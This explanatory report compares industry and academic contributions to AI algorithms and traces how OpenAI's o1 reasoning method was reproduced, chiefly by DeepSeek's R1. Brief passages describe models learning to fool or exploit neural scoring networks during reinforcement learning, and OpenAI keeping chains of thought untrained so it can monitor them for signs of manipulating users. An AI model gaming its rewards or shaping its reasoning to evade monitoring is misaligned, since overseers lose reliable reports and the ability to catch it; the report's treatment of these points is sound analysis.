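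Five of the 29 industry papers came from DeepSeek. Developers are more likely to use and cite their own work, so a catalogue built from DeepSeek's model will overstate DeepSeek's share. Without those five, the count would be 24 to seven.

An earlier study, *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023), counted how often developers adopted each company's innovations. It took a list of innovations from a survey of large language models, traced each one to the first paper that described it, and checked which ones appeared in the ten largest language models with public documentation as of June 2023. Developers had adopted Google's innovations most often, not counting those from DeepMind, which was then a separate laboratory. They had adopted OpenAI's about a third as often, followed by Meta's and DeepMind's.

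This ranking also includes methods used after pretraining, such as instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. OpenAI's important work on instruction tuning would not appear in Barnett's catalogue. But each innovation counts once for every model that uses it, so a company with one nearly universal idea, such as the Transformer, scores highly even if its other ideas were less popular. The ranking therefore shows whose work mattered most to the models of that time rather than how many good ideas each company had.

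Google lost its lead in the size of training runs despite its record as an inventor. Cottier and colleagues also compared the largest training runs. Google led for much of the 2010s, but by 2023 OpenAI, then less than eight years old, held the record with GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by a group that included many former OpenAI employees, had trained Claude 2 with an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Google's largest run. A small team with a promising approach can therefore become a large laboratory within a few years if investors believe in it, as SSI is trying to do.

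University researchers may also produce ideas that are missing from both lists because no large developer has adopted them. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, looked for such ideas in AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020. They sorted the papers by whether the team was all from universities, all from companies, or mixed.

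Academic teams published most of the papers, but company teams had more influence. Among papers published in 2015, those from industry-only teams were 74% more likely to be in the most-cited 10% five years later. The researchers also examined 173 well-known language and vision models. Universities produced most of the leading models around 2012, when deep learning began to take over the field. In 2022, industry teams produced 25 leading models and academic teams produced two.

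Model counts overstate the companies' lead in ideas. To enter the dataset, a model needed at least 1,000 citations and use in large projects, conditions that a company with many chips can meet more easily. A model may also combine dozens of other people's ideas. A language model that a company trained in 2022 probably used byte-pair encoding and the AdamW optimizer, both academic inventions in Barnett's catalogue.

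Liang and colleagues found that academic teams wrote more novel papers than industry teams. They scored a paper as novel if it cited an unusual combination of earlier work, and in 2020 the median score of academic teams was 2.8 times that of industry teams. The difference remained after they adjusted for team size, seniority, past citations and subfield. Among papers by mixed teams, those whose first and last authors came from universities tended to be more novel and less cited than those led by company researchers.

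An unusual set of citations does not reliably show that a paper contains a good idea. One of the highly novel papers applied a Bayesian method to chest X-rays, which is a new combination but unlikely to be as influential as the Transformer. In other sciences, novel papers tend to collect more citations in the long run. The academic AI papers did not catch up, so their novelty may have had little value, or other researchers may have overlooked them. There is some evidence that they were overlooked, because company researchers mostly cited other company researchers, while academics cited more widely.

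Researchers also move between universities and companies. Liang and colleagues point out that most scientists in industry trained at universities, and that companies attract them with compute, data and higher pay. In industry-only teams, the more junior researchers had been publishing for about 5.4 years on average, compared with 3.4 years in academic teams. This difference is consistent with people earning a doctorate before joining a company, but doesn't prove it.

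These moves make it hard to say where an idea came from. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, had no company affiliation when it appeared in 2012. A journal reprinted the paper in 2017, and by then Sutskever, one of its three authors, worked at OpenAI. The database that Cottier and colleagues used therefore credited OpenAI with the paper, one of the most cited in the dataset, and they had to remove it by hand. Even correct records can mislead in a similar way. When a professor develops an idea for years and publishes it after joining a company, the company gets the credit.

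### The few innovations that made most of the difference

A list of 36 innovations treats a faster way to divide up a calculation as equal to the Transformer. Since this report is about breakthroughs, it matters which of the innovations produced large gains, and Gundlach and colleagues found that very few did. They compared the methods of 2012 with those of 2023, at the compute of a leading model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. In the revised version of their paper, the gain breaks down into three factors:

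352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla rule) × 2.6 (the other innovations tested) ≈ 3,400

The Chinchilla rule replaced an earlier one, published by OpenAI in 2020, for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. The Transformer alone accounts for 72% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The smaller improvements added even less in combination than their separate effects suggested. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes that developers had made to the Transformer since 2017. Multiplying the separate effects gave an expected 3.4-fold gain, but they found a 1.3-fold gain.

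They also noticed that the papers introducing a method usually reported a larger gain than later papers that tested it alongside others. Inventors benefit from a good result and may have spent more time tuning the new method than the old one. For someone choosing among hundreds of published ideas, a small team's claim of a twofold gain is therefore weak evidence until another group reproduces the result.

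If the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule produced most of the measured gain, the count of 29 industry papers to seven academic ones mostly shows where routine improvements came from. That leaves only two examples of pretraining breakthroughs, both from large laboratories. Google's researchers developed the Transformer using 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and DeepMind's experiments for the Chinchilla rule used more than 2,000 times as much.

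Compute cannot explain why Google, and not a university, invented the Transformer, since many universities could have paid for the experiments. Google employed many language researchers and had a translation service that needed a faster method, which may be enough to explain it. The Chinchilla rule, however, describes how the best balance between model size and training data changes as models grow, so researchers had to train many models of different sizes to find it, which no university was likely to do in 2022.

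### Why a small team might not recognise a breakthrough

A small team can invent a method without finding out how good it is. Gundlach and colleagues trained modern Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes and compared how fast they improved. Epoch AI reports that in the first version of their paper, the Transformer's gain was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. In the revised version, the first figure is 7.9. These experiments are tiny, since one H100 chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP in about a second at top speed.

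Between those two points, compute rose 30-fold and the gain rose about fourfold, or about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. A team that had tested the Transformer only at 10¹⁵ FLOP would have known it was a good method, but could not have distinguished it from one whose gain was also 6.3 and stayed there as compute increased. At the compute of a large training run, the Transformer's gain would be hundreds of times larger than the other method's.

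Other methods show even less of their benefit at small scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, points out that the Chinchilla rule and the rule it replaced give about the same result at 10²⁰ FLOP. At the compute of today's largest models, the newer rule gives a tenfold gain or more. A group limited to runs of 10²⁰ FLOP would have compared the two and concluded that the choice didn't matter.

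A method could also look worse than the old one in small tests. Suppose its gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute and reaches 1, the break-even point, at 10²⁰ FLOP:

| Compute (FLOP) | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁰ | 10²² | 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

A team that tested this hypothetical method only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would find that it needed four times as much compute as the old one and would probably drop it, while a company that tried it at 10²² FLOP would adopt it immediately.

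Multi-query attention reduces the memory that a Transformer needs while it generates text. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the method's inventor tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so the benefit was hard to see. Developers adopted it for larger models that ran short of memory, including Google's PaLM. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago also tried multi-query attention on a reduced version of GPT-2 and found that it saved no training compute.

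Small tests also often make ideas look better than they are. Epoch AI recounts that Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said many innovations do well in small tests and badly in large ones. Forethought cites a study which found that removing low-quality text from the training data helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is better to leave everything in. A small team will therefore underrate some of its best ideas and overrate others that are useless to anyone with more chips.

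Reasoning models may be another example. If a model gets every answer wrong, reinforcement learning has no correct answers to reward. Forethought says that small models also stop improving much sooner under this kind of training, though nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute. Epoch AI thinks that training a model like GPT-2 this way would probably have been a waste of time. Someone who had the idea in 2019 could have tested it correctly and still seen it fail.

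Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how quickly AI might improve, doubts that this obstacle is so serious. He argues that researchers can run several small experiments and extrapolate. In the invented example above, a team that tested the method at 10¹⁷, 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP would see its disadvantage shrink from eightfold to fourfold to twofold. The team could then predict that the method would overtake the old one, without doing a run large enough to show it. Davidson also observes that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though few runs are now at the largest scale.

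Josephson replies that an experiment a leading laboratory considers small may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is more than most outside researchers can get. He thinks tests of this size are large enough to show which methods improve with scale, and that companies with a lot of compute can explore more methods.

The extrapolation also has to be accurate, and the team has to want to do it. Results at each size vary with the settings and the data, and a new method usually starts out badly tuned. A researcher who sees an eightfold disadvantage needs a strong reason to run the next two experiments. The Transformer's inventors did not have this problem because their method was better from the start.

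Barnett doubts that American restrictions on chip exports will slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, since the chips those countries already have are enough for most experiments. Josephson expects the restrictions to slow it, because the benefits of the most valuable methods appear only at scale. Their evidence conflicts less than their conclusions do, because Barnett counted the compute used in the paper that introduced each method, while Josephson was interested in the compute needed to see its full benefit. Multi-query attention, for example, took little compute to invent, but its value became clear years later on much larger models.

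This suggests that small teams publish many ideas and large companies find out which ones matter. It fits Liang and colleagues' finding that universities lead on novelty and companies on influence. This arrangement would give a large laboratory an advantage that has little to do with its own inventiveness, because it can retest published ideas that failed at small scale.

Forethought goes further, arguing that more compute makes good methods easier to notice. If nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026, a clumsy version might be only 100 times better than an LSTM rather than 1,000, but researchers would still see the difference at once. On this view, compute partly replaces good judgement about which ideas to pursue, and a company with enough compute doesn't need the most talented researchers to find the next method of this kind.

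### How far the scale argument can be trusted

Most of these arguments depend on results from small models. Gundlach and colleagues trained their models with between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and their LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷. They used the results to estimate gains at up to 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI calls this "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude, though for the LSTMs it is closer to six.

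A small error in the trend becomes very large when extrapolated that far. Starting from a gain of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and multiplying by 2.6 for each of the eight tenfold steps to 10²³ gives a gain of about 13,000. If the true factor is 2.3, the gain is about 5,000, and if it is 2.9, about 32,000. The trend could also change direction within that range, and no experiment on small models would reveal it.

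The LSTM results are less certain than the Transformer results. Researchers have spent years finding the best settings for Transformers of different sizes, and Gundlach and colleagues' Transformer results agree fairly well with other studies. But they found very little work on how LSTMs behave as they grow. Better settings might improve large LSTMs and so reduce the Transformer's gain. As a precedent, they note that researchers long believed stochastic gradient descent, an older training procedure, was far worse than newer ones for Transformers, until someone found settings that removed most of the difference.

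Other studies give mixed support for scale-dependence. Gundlach and colleagues cite one group that found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs on speech recordings. They cite another that compared several designs for translation, including Transformer-LSTM hybrids, and found little difference. Most of the newer methods that Gundlach and colleagues examined also had roughly constant gains across scales, and other studies suggest the same of new optimizers such as Muon. Scale-dependence may therefore be rare, though it seems to be common among the few methods that matter most.

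There may be more methods whose gains grow with compute than they thought. They assumed a constant twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Forethought cites one study that estimated a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that estimated a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

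Hans Gundlach told Epoch AI that the project's experiments were so small because it was short of compute. His group at MIT had an important question about large models but could not afford to train them. A university team that suspected its new method's benefits depended on scale would face the same problem, unless it found a company willing to run the test.

The argument about recognising a breakthrough requires only modest scale-dependence, so it could hold even if the exact numbers are wrong. It would be enough for the Transformer's gain to rise from 6-fold to 100-fold, rather than to 13,000-fold. The argument does not apply to a method with a huge advantage at every scale, which is the kind Byrnes expects. Nothing in the record of pretraining since 2012 looks like that, except perhaps the Transformer, whose gain in small tests was less than tenfold. Byrnes can answer that the record covers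 only language models.

### When AI systems do the research

Ho expects large laboratories to benefit more within a few years from using copies of their own models to do research. How much this helps depends on what economists call the returns to research, *r*. Epoch AI explains that doubling all the research effort spent so far multiplies training efficiency by 2ʳ, so efficiency doubles if *r* is 1 and quadruples if *r* is 2. If *r* is above 1, automated researchers could improve their own software fast enough for progress to keep accelerating, even without new chips. If *r* is below 1, each round of improvement is smaller than the last and the process fades.

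Published estimates of the returns to research fall on both sides of 1. Some are based on the compute needed for a given capability falling about threefold a year, which Epoch AI thinks is too slow. Its own best guess is tenfold, with a range of two to 50. Faster progress from the same number of researchers would mean higher returns. But these estimates also attribute all the progress to researchers, and part of it may have come from running the Transformer on more and more chips, in which case the true returns are lower.

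The second correction matters more for where breakthroughs come from. If the best methods can be identified only through large experiments, a thousand automated researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips. Only companies with plenty of compute could use them well, so automation would add to the advantage that large laboratories already have. A university that rented the same AI system would get more ideas and better code but would still lack the compute to test the ideas at scale.

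Automated researchers might find ways around the shortage. They could be better than people at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, which is the skill Davidson emphasises. They might also find many improvements that work at any scale, or concentrate on data and on practice tasks for reinforcement learning, where large training runs may matter less. The Epoch AI post describes such routes as possible but probably difficult, since human researchers would otherwise have found more of these improvements already. It gives about a 15% chance that software efficiency will improve 100,000-fold in a single year.

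Small teams would gain most if the remaining breakthroughs were hard to think of but took little computing power to test, as Byrnes believes. Automated researchers could then search through many unusual ideas on modest hardware, and anyone with access to a good enough model could take part. Frontier laboratories decide who gets access and when. If they used their best models internally before selling them, they could search first, including in areas that large companies have so far left to universities.

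## How OpenAI's reasoning method was reproduced

Reasoning models are the best-documented case of a large laboratory finding a new method and trying to keep it secret. OpenAI had an early version by November 2023, according to Shlegeris. It announced the result in September 2024 without explaining the method. Two Chinese companies published models with similar scores 130 days later and described how they had trained them.

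### Rumours before the announcement

In late November 2023, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Two unnamed people told Reuters about the letter and called it one of the key developments before the board briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, identified the secret project as Q*. Another source soon told The Verge that the board had not received such a letter.

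The rumour fits Shlegeris's date, but it gave rivals little useful information. It came with no demonstration, and its most specific claim was that the system did well at grade-school mathematics. _Possible OpenAI's Q* breakthrough_, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, passed on a guess, based on the name, that OpenAI might have combined Q-learning with A*. Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, and A* is a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path through a network. The post also mentioned that DeepMind was working on tree search, the technique behind its Go program AlphaGo. Both ideas involve a separate procedure that searches through possible steps, and some outsiders still expected o1 to use one.

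### What OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, and published scores for both. With one attempt per problem, o1-preview solved 45% of the 2024 AIME problems and o1 solved 74%. Two graphs showed o1's accuracy rising steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more compute spent on each answer. OpenAI also published the chains of thought that o1-preview wrote for several difficult problems.

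The announcement left out most of what a rival would need to repeat the training, including the model's size, the practice problems, how answers were rewarded and the amount of compute. OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought, citing user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor them, for example for signs that the model was manipulating a user. It thought monitoring would work only if it did not train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered reasoning. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took competitive advantage to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train their own models on o1's reasoning.

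Hiding the chains of thought made direct copying harder, but OpenAI still showed rivals which method to pursue by crediting the improvement to reinforcement learning on those chains. It said the model had learned to correct its mistakes and to try another approach when one failed. *o1 a technical primer* concluded that o1 used no separate search procedure, and that reinforcement learning had taught the model to search for a solution within its own text. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but DeepSeek's results later showed that such a method was enough.

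### False trails

Other observers thought OpenAI had trained o1 on step-by-step reasoning written by people, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI researchers had described training of this kind in a 2023 paper. A related idea was the process reward model, a second neural network that judges each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. OpenAI's announcement may have encouraged these interpretations, because the best AIME result it reported for o1, 93%, came from using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers.

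DeepSeek tried process reward models and tree search itself, and *DeepSeek-R1* explains why it gave up on both. A model could learn to fool the scoring network. Reasoning also often has no clear boundaries between steps, and it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from other models may be unreliable, and people cannot label enough steps by hand.

Tree search explores many possible continuations and uses a second network to estimate which are promising. It works well in chess, where a player has a limited number of legal moves. A language model chooses from a huge vocabulary at every point, so the possibilities multiply much faster. DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand from each point, but this could leave the model stuck on a mediocre solution. DeepSeek also had difficulty training the second network to be accurate enough to keep improving the model.

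DeepSeek says its failures do not prove that these techniques cannot work. In January 2025, researchers at Microsoft published rStar-Math, which used tree search and a network that scored reasoning steps to bring a small model to 53% on the AIME. That was a good result for a model of that size, though far below o1's score. Outsiders must have spent time and compute on these approaches that they could have spent on the simpler one, but nobody has measured how much.

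### The first rival models

| Date | Days after o1-preview | Model | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | 69 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | Use through a chat service |
| 28 November 2024 | 77 | QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | Weights |
| 19 December 2024 | 98 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google) | Use through Google's services |
| 20 January 2025 | 130 | Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot AI) | Use through a chat service, and a paper on the method |
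| 20 January 2025 | 130 | DeepSeek-R1 | Weights and a paper on the method |

DeepSeek reported that its November preview scored 52.5% on the AIME, and QwQ-32B-Preview scored 50%. Both scores were above o1-preview's but well below o1's. Rivals therefore took about ten weeks to match o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September, and about four months to match o1, the better model it had described.

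R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, and the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024 scored 79.2%. R1 was released 34 days after that date, but 130 days is a fairer measure of the replication lag because OpenAI had already reported 74% in September. The day after R1's release, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI wrote in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025) that OpenAI was probably still ahead, because it had already announced a stronger model, o3.

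Moonshot AI reported 77.5% for Kimi k1.5 and said it had used neither tree search nor a process reward model. The two papers appeared on the same day, so neither company could have learned the method from the other's paper. Both had seen OpenAI's announcement, so these were not independent rediscoveries, but the two teams arrived at much the same simple method when nothing more than the announcement was public.

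Anthropic may have succeeded even sooner. In a footnote, Anson Ho of Epoch AI says he heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. He finds this plausible, but he names no source, and no document confirms it. Anthropic's first public reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out on 24 February 2025, 165 days after o1-preview. If the story is true, Anthropic's lag was about five months shorter than the release dates suggest. It would still be unclear how much the announcement helped, because Anthropic could already have been working on something similar or have heard about OpenAI's work through employees.

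### Training R1-Zero

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model that had only been pretrained. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

DeepSeek gave the model short instructions to write out its reasoning, then its answer, and to mark where each began and ended. DeepSeek gave no advice about how to reason. A program calculated the reward, giving equal weight to a correct answer and the required format.

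DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which gives each answer a credit, or advantage, relative to the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers and one is correct. Leaving out the format reward, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25. The average squared distance from the mean is (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.433. The advantages are then:

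correct answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

each wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

A correct answer's advantage depends only on the proportion of answers that are correct, and it is larger when that proportion is smaller. If one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.87.

The algorithm limits how much any answer can affect a single update of the model, which is called clipping. It also penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced this copy every 400 steps. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

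R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem. The answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek presents this as the model learning to reflect on its work. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who refereed the paper, cautioned in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the text may not show how the model actually reached its result, because the training rewards every token of a successful answer, including any detours.

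### Why the base model mattered

The model learns nothing from a problem if every answer in the group is wrong. Kambhampati points out that the method therefore needs a model that is already a decent guesser, which V3-Base was.

A model that has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ chance of solving it at least once in 16 independent attempts. At p = 15.6%, R1-Zero's average on the AIME before training, that chance is 93%. It falls to 15% at p = 1% and to less than 2% at p = 0.1%, so a weak model would use nearly all its compute on groups of answers it can't learn from.

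DeepSeek's early experiments are consistent with this. It first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither made meaningful progress on the AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. DeepSeek saw large gains only when it moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. Size was not the only factor, since DeepSeek later got gains with a 7-billion-parameter model that its developer, Alibaba, had specialised in mathematics.

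### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but it mixed English and Chinese in the same answer and its reasoning was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore started again from V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages.

1. DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct answers, had people and another model rewrite them in a more natural style, and trained V3-Base to imitate them. This is called the cold start.
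2. It applied the same kind of reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the resulting model write many answers and kept the correct, readable ones, a technique called rejection sampling. It trained on about 600,000 of these together with about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again on a wider range of tasks. Rules still scored the reasoning problems, while neural networks trained on preferences and safety labels scored the rest.

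*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the stages were ordered this way because neural scoring networks are easier to fool than rules. DeepSeek used these networks only after the model's reasoning was well established, and then only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them when given more.

DeepSeek tested the model after each stage. The table shows its scores in mathematics and instruction following, and how often an automated judge preferred its answers.

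| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | Following instructions, IF-Eval (%) | Preferred answers, AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, after stage 4 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

In mathematics, R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero. The four stages mostly made the model more useful to ordinary users, though they also improved its programming considerably. The simplest part of the recipe had already produced most of the mathematical ability that made o1 remarkable. This makes it harder for a company to protect such a method by keeping the details of a long procedure secret.

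### What the training cost

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in Nature on 17 September, and DeepSeek disclosed the training cost for the first time. The total was $294,000, at a rental price of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip. R1-Zero cost $202,000, the training examples $10,000 and R1 itself $82,000. DeepSeek used 512 chips for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1, or less than 12 days altogether.

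These figures leave out most of the cost of starting from nothing. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of the base model at about $6 million, roughly 20 times as much. DeepSeek's calculation also leaves out preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model. Its cost table has no entry for salaries or the failed attempts with tree search and process reward models.

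For a rival that already had a strong base model, however, $294,000 is a reasonable guide to what the compute for the final runs would cost. Many companies and some universities could afford that. The method was cheap compared with the model it improved, so a laboratory could try it without waiting for a new data centre.

The loss of the secret also affected prices. OpenAI was charging $60 per million output tokens for o1, while DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1. Lambert attributed OpenAI's price partly to the cost of running the model on long texts and partly to a lack of competitors.

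### Ingredients that were already public

Most of the ideas in R1's recipe were older than o1. In 2022, researchers at Google showed that language models solve more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. The same year, Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford published STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a method in which a model writes out its reasoning for many questions and researchers train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. They then repeat the process with the improved model.

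STaR had already trained a model to imitate its own reasoning when that reasoning led to the known correct answer. It did not use wrong answers to train the model away from mistakes. Its main experiments used a model with 6 billion parameters, far weaker than V3-Base. Given DeepSeek's failures with small models, a team that tried R1-Zero's method on STaR's model in 2022 might well have seen little improvement and stopped.

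DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, in a paper on its mathematical model DeepSeekMath. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. That network is often about as large as the main model, so it takes a lot of memory, and the prediction is especially hard when a long answer may change direction halfway through. GRPO replaces the prediction with the average reward for a group of answers to the same question. In DeepSeekMath, a trained network still scored the answers. The DeepSeek researcher who proposed GRPO later introduced rule-based rewards for mathematics.

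GRPO was helpful but probably not essential. When DeepSeek compared it with PPO on a smaller model, PPO did much worse with a common default setting but nearly as well after careful tuning. Lambert thinks that many of the algorithm's small details are interchangeable, and that the rewards and the problems used for training matter more.

In November 2024, the Allen Institute for AI published Tülu 3, which used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and the same basic reward as R1-Zero. Tülu 3 appeared ten weeks after o1-preview, so it is weaker evidence of independent discovery than STaR or DeepSeekMath, but it shows that a non-profit laboratory could publish this part of the method before DeepSeek did. However, Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, says his team normally trained for only hundreds of steps, compared with thousands for R1-Zero.

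He describes R1's first two stages as larger versions of ideas that researchers had already discussed extensively. In September 2024, outsiders mainly lacked a reason to combine these ideas, apply them to a strong model and keep training for thousands of steps. OpenAI's graphs gave them that reason by showing that accuracy was still rising with more reinforcement learning.

### The second wave

R1's publication let many more groups try the method. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way.

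One of the earliest and cheapest reproductions was TinyZero, which Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, released within days of R1. They used reinforcement learning to teach small models the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model with 3 billion parameters learned to try different combinations and check its results for less than $30 of compute, but one with half a billion parameters did not get that far. TinyZero reproduced the behaviour DeepSeek had described, but only on a narrow puzzle, and its models could not compete with R1 at mathematics or programming.

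Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open models, started Open-R1 in the same month to rebuild the missing parts of DeepSeek's work, including the training data and code. By May 2025 it had released 350,000 checked examples of reasoning and a 7-billion-parameter model comparable to one of DeepSeek's small ones. Because R1 had generated the examples, Open-R1 had reproduced DeepSeek's distilled models, the small models trained on R1's outputs, but not the reinforcement learning behind R1.

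Two other projects did reproduce the reinforcement learning at a larger scale, both starting from Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek had used the same model for a smaller version of R1-Zero, which scored 47% on the AIME. Open-Reasoner-Zero, from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, reached 48% with a tenth of the training steps. It used PPO instead of GRPO, with the setting that had also worked best in DeepSeek's comparison.

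ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO in March 2025 and reached 50% with half as many training steps as DeepSeek. The published method was not enough to get this result, since a plain version of GRPO reached only 30%. The team then made several changes, including loosening the clipping limit and filtering out questions whose sampled answers were all correct or all incorrect. They complained that both OpenAI and DeepSeek had concealed key details of their training. Lambert had noted the day after R1's release that the R1 paper did not describe the training data or the exact rewards.

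DeepSeek gave more of these details in its revised paper of September 2025. It listed the types of training problem and reported that a low clipping limit hurts performance, while a very high one can make training unstable. By then, ByteDance's team had discovered independently that clipping matters. The secrecy had made some extra work for other groups, but only for a few months.

None of these projects matched R1. The best score from reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter model was 50%, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero, whose base model had about 20 times as many parameters. DeepSeek got 72.6% from the same small base model by training it on R1's outputs. A group with modest resources could therefore get a much better model by training on a strong model's outputs than by using reinforcement learning. To match the strong model without those outputs, the group would also have needed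 a better base model.

### Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's outputs?

In January 2025, media reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models to train R1. If R1 had learned to reason by copying o1, that would show that distillation is hard to stop, but not that DeepSeek had worked out OpenAI's method.

DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company trained R1's base model, V3-Base, only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3-Base may therefore have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add such text in the final phase of pretraining. It has not published its training data, so outsiders cannot check these claims.

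OpenAI had hidden o1's raw chains of thought, so through ordinary use of the product DeepSeek could have collected o1's answers and summaries, but not the long reasoning that R1 learned to write. A denial about reasoning examples does not rule out the use of OpenAI outputs elsewhere, such as in the 200,000 examples of other tasks in stage 3, some of which DeepSeek took from the training data for an earlier model.

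DeepSeek also ran a test to address the suspicion that its base model had already been trained on o1's reasoning. It applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1-preview. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 exam, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. The method can therefore improve a model that was not trained on any text from o1. However, the 2024 score was far below R1's 80%, and Qwen2-Math's training data could still have included text from older OpenAI models.

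DeepSeek's wording is unclear about whether it ran this experiment before o1 came out or only used a base model from before then. If it ran the experiment before o1, DeepSeek would have found the method independently. But the stated purpose of the test suggests that only the age of the base model mattered, and at least the scores on the 2025 exam must date from after o1's release.

The independent reproductions are better evidence than DeepSeek's own assurances. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure R1 was not trained on OpenAI examples. But he thought other laboratories' attempts showed that DeepSeek's method could produce very high performance without them. Sun found DeepSeek's reply as convincing as could be expected in a publication.

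Many of those reproductions started from Alibaba's Qwen models, which limits what they show. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that even random rewards considerably improved the mathematics scores of some Qwen models, while similar training did little for models from other developers. Qwen's pretraining may have included a lot of material that made reasoning easy to bring out, and some of that material may have come from other companies' models. The reproductions support the claim that the method works without o1's chains of thought, but they don't show that it would work as well on a base model that had never seen text written by AI.

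Some people have looked for evidence in the models' writing. Each model overuses certain words and phrases, and a model trained on another's outputs may overuse the same ones. Epoch AI says such comparisons could suggest that DeepSeek first trained on OpenAI's outputs and later switched to Gemini's, but it is unsure how much weight to give them. Similar phrases could also come from AI-written web pages.

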